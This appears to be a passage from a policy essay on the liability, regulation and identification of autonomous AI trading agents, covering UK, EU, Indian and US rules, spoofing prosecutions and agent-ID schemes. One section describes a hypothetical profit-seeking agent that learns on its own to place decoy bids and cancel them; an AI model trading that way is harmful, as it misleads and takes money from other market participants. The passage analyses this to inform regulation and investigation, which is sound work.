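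It is still unclear what "reasonable steps" would mean for an agent that makes its own trades. The law firm Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that companies have asked for clearer guidance and that a parliamentary committee wanted it by the end of 2026. Regulators also have few cases to learn from. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, which should produce better evidence.

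The British approach may handle agents that revise themselves better than India's. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) suggests that an update can require a new legal assessment if it gives an agent new data, lets it take a new kind of action or reduces human oversight. By that standard, AllPath's operator would have needed a new assessment on 27 August, when he let proposals take effect without his approval. Moving a stop-loss would probably not have required one. Reviewing changes in an agent's powers is much more practical than reviewing every change in its logic, but it relies on firm limits to contain the bad ones.

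### A manipulative strategy that no one designed

Suppose an agent has 10 ETH to sell on an exchange with an order book, where the best bid is $2,999. It places a bid for 500 ETH at $2,998. Other programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their own bids to $3,004. The agent sells its 10 ETH at that price, cancels the large bid and makes $50 more than it would have at $2,999. An agent that learns from its profits could learn this trick by accident and then use it 100 times a day.

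If a person did this on an American futures exchange, it would be spoofing. The Commodity Exchange Act defines the offence as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough to establish that intent.

Prosecutors have proved such intent against a futures trader who used a program. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the spoofing ban. His software placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, or as soon as somebody began to fill them. About 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

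An agent that learned on its own to place large decoy bids and cancel them would leave the same statistical pattern as one instructed to do so, but nobody would have asked for the decoys. The principal wanted a return, and the developer trained the agent to seek one. If neither knew about the bids, it is hard to see who intended to cancel them.

A principal who learns that the agent cancels nearly all its large bids, and leaves it running, is in a much worse legal position than one who hasn't noticed, which gives principals a reason not to check. The duty to supervise partly offsets this, since the CFTC can penalise a registered firm for failing to supervise its business diligently without proving that the firm intended any manipulation. A private person trading their own money usually has no such duty.

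An agent's purpose is easier to investigate than a person's, because an investigator can rerun the agent in a simulated market where other traders ignore large bids. If the agent placed such bids to move the price, it should stop once it learns that they don't work. Stopping would be good evidence that it was trying to raise its selling price by misleading other traders, but if it carried on, the bids probably served some other purpose. Evidence of the agent's purpose would not show that its principal or developer had a guilty mind, and American law would need a new rule to attribute that purpose to either of them.

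EU law avoids much of this difficulty. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The person responsible can defend the order by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. The agent's 500-ETH bid gave a false signal regardless of anyone's intent. The regulation applies to financial instruments, but MiCA has a similar ban for crypto-assets that trade on platforms. Serious criminal cases still require intent.

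Judging by effects risks penalizing honest traders, who also cancel large orders when news arrives. A firm that faces penalties for misleading signals may prevent its agent from cancelling orders quickly, which would make market making riskier and widen spreads. I still expect the European approach to work better for learned strategies, at least for civil penalties and orders to stop the conduct, because officials can't prove intent if nobody intended to mislead. An honest firm can use its records to show that news arrived.

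Competition law has a gap like the one in spoofing law. American cartel law penalizes agreements, so it does not cover pricing programs that learned to punish undercutting without making an agreement.

### The user, the developer or the broker

The case for holding the user liable is that the user chose the goal, receives the profit and can switch the agent off. If users kept the gains from manipulation while somebody else paid the fines, they would favour the most aggressive agents on the market. But a retail customer who types "maximise my return" cannot practically find out that the agent will bluff with large bids. Making that customer pay would compensate the victims but do little to prevent further manipulation.

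A developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can. Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent, and a proper test for manipulative trading costs $200,000. The developer can run it once, at $20 per user, while a simpler $500 test commissioned by each user would cost $5 million in total. The user can prevent harm more cheaply when the behaviour comes from that user's instructions or from notes the agent wrote while working for them, because the developer may never see either. A company that releases an open model can't know who is trading with it.

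American prosecutors tried to hold Jitesh Thakkar responsible for software his company wrote for Navinder Sarao, the London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to trade. Thakkar argued that he had built what a customer asked for and was not part of any scheme. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. If it is that hard to convict a programmer who wrote a suspicious function for a customer, a criminal case against the maker of a general-purpose language model would be harder.

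India and the United States both rely on the broker because it sees every order its customers place, can block the next one and is already under supervision. But it doesn't see orders placed through other brokers. An agent could place its large bid through one broker and sell through another, and neither would see both orders. Heavy liability might also lead brokers to refuse agents. Freshfields describes a milder version of this problem from the Mills Review, in which a firm that can't establish who pays for a third-party agent's mistake will probably make a person confirm every step.

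These arguments support different kinds of liability. The firm that deploys an agent for customers should be liable first to regulators and injured customers, without proof of intent, and can then recover money from its supplier under their contract. Criminal punishment should depend on what a particular person knew. This is close to the British position, and it works as long as a regulated firm is involved. When a private person runs an open model against a liquidity pool, that user may be the only one who can be pursued.

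### What different identifiers prove

All of this assumes that an investigator can connect a trade to an agent and the agent to a person. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review treats these as separate needs. A firm must be able to verify the person who grants authority, and it also needs an "Agent ID" that establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what powers. The UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards.

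Researchers and developers have proposed several ways to identify agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, rather than only to the model. Thousands of agents may run on the same version of Claude, and a trader who loses money to one of them needs to know which one. The identifier could link to information such as who deployed the instance, what tests the system has passed and whether it has caused earlier incidents. Its reliability depends on whoever issues it and vouches for that information.

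ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from 2025, has no central issuer. Anyone can register an agent and receive a unique token that points to a file describing the agent. A second registry collects feedback from the agent's customers, and a third records the results of independent checks, such as re-running a task or verifying a cryptographic proof. Registration proves which blockchain account controls the agent's entry, but not who owns that account or whether the description is true. The proposal acknowledges that fake customers can inflate an agent's reputation.

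The token can also be transferred to a new owner. If an agent with two years of good feedback is sold to a thief, the agent keeps that feedback.

| Identifier | Who issues it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| European algorithm code | The investment firm | Which of the firm's algorithms made or executed a decision | What the algorithm contained that day |
| Indian exchange identifier | The exchange | Which registered algorithm an order claims to come from | Whether the algorithm followed its declared logic |
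| Hash of an identity document | Nobody, since anyone can compute it | Which model, tools and code the agent should have | Whom the agent acts for |
| Chan and colleagues' instance ID | A developer, deployer or other issuer | Which running agent took part, plus facts the issuer vouches for | Whether the issuer is honest |
| ERC-8004 token | A public contract | Which account controls an agent's entry | The owner's name and the agent's real abilities |

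None of these would be enough for a know-your-agent rule. For the $1 million agent, a useful record would combine the principal's verified identity, a signed mandate with an expiry date, and the version of the agent that made each trade. A regulated broker already has the principal's identity and could store the mandate. Only recording the version requires new technology, such as the provenance proofs that VeriTrade attaches to its orders. The FCA has said it will work with industry and AI companies on a framework that covers agent identity and delegated authority.

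### Privacy and evasion

A public identifier is meant to make an agent trustworthy, but it can also help other traders exploit the agent. If the $1 million agent's identifier links all its deposits, anyone who knows its drawdown rule can work out how far ETH must fall to trigger the rule, and bots could sell just before the agent does. Rivals could also copy its strategy. The link is permanent on a blockchain, so one careless disclosure of the owner's name would connect the owner to years of trades.

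A personal agent that used one identifier for shopping, banking and investing would let companies combine records that people now keep apart. Malcolm (2026), writing for Britain's data-protection regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says developers should design for privacy from the start. Detailed guidance is due in spring 2027.

A broker or other trusted issuer could avoid some of this by holding the owner's name and giving the agent a different identifier for each market. A zero-knowledge proof could then show a counterparty that a licensed firm had checked the owner, without revealing who the owner is. After a suspected crime, a court could order the firm to disclose the name. However, the issuer would know a great deal, which would make it an obvious target for hackers.

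The stronger objection is that operators can evade identification. An agent that controls a web browser can log in to its owner's account and click the same buttons as a person. The FCA asks firms to work out how they will tell when they are dealing with an agent, which implies that they often can't. An operator whose agent gets a bad reputation can also register a new one. If a new identifier costs $1 and one manipulative trade earns $50, losing the old identifier is no deterrent. Requiring a large deposit or a verified owner would make starting again harder, but would also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

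An identification rule works best where somebody can refuse an order. An exchange can reject an order that lacks an identifier, and a broker can give an unidentified agent a lower limit. Nobody can add such a check to a Uniswap v2 pool. Regulators could require identification from the websites through which most people reach the pool, and from the exchanges where they turn ETH into dollars. But if an agent sends its transactions straight to the contract, the rule would apply only when its owner tried to cash out.
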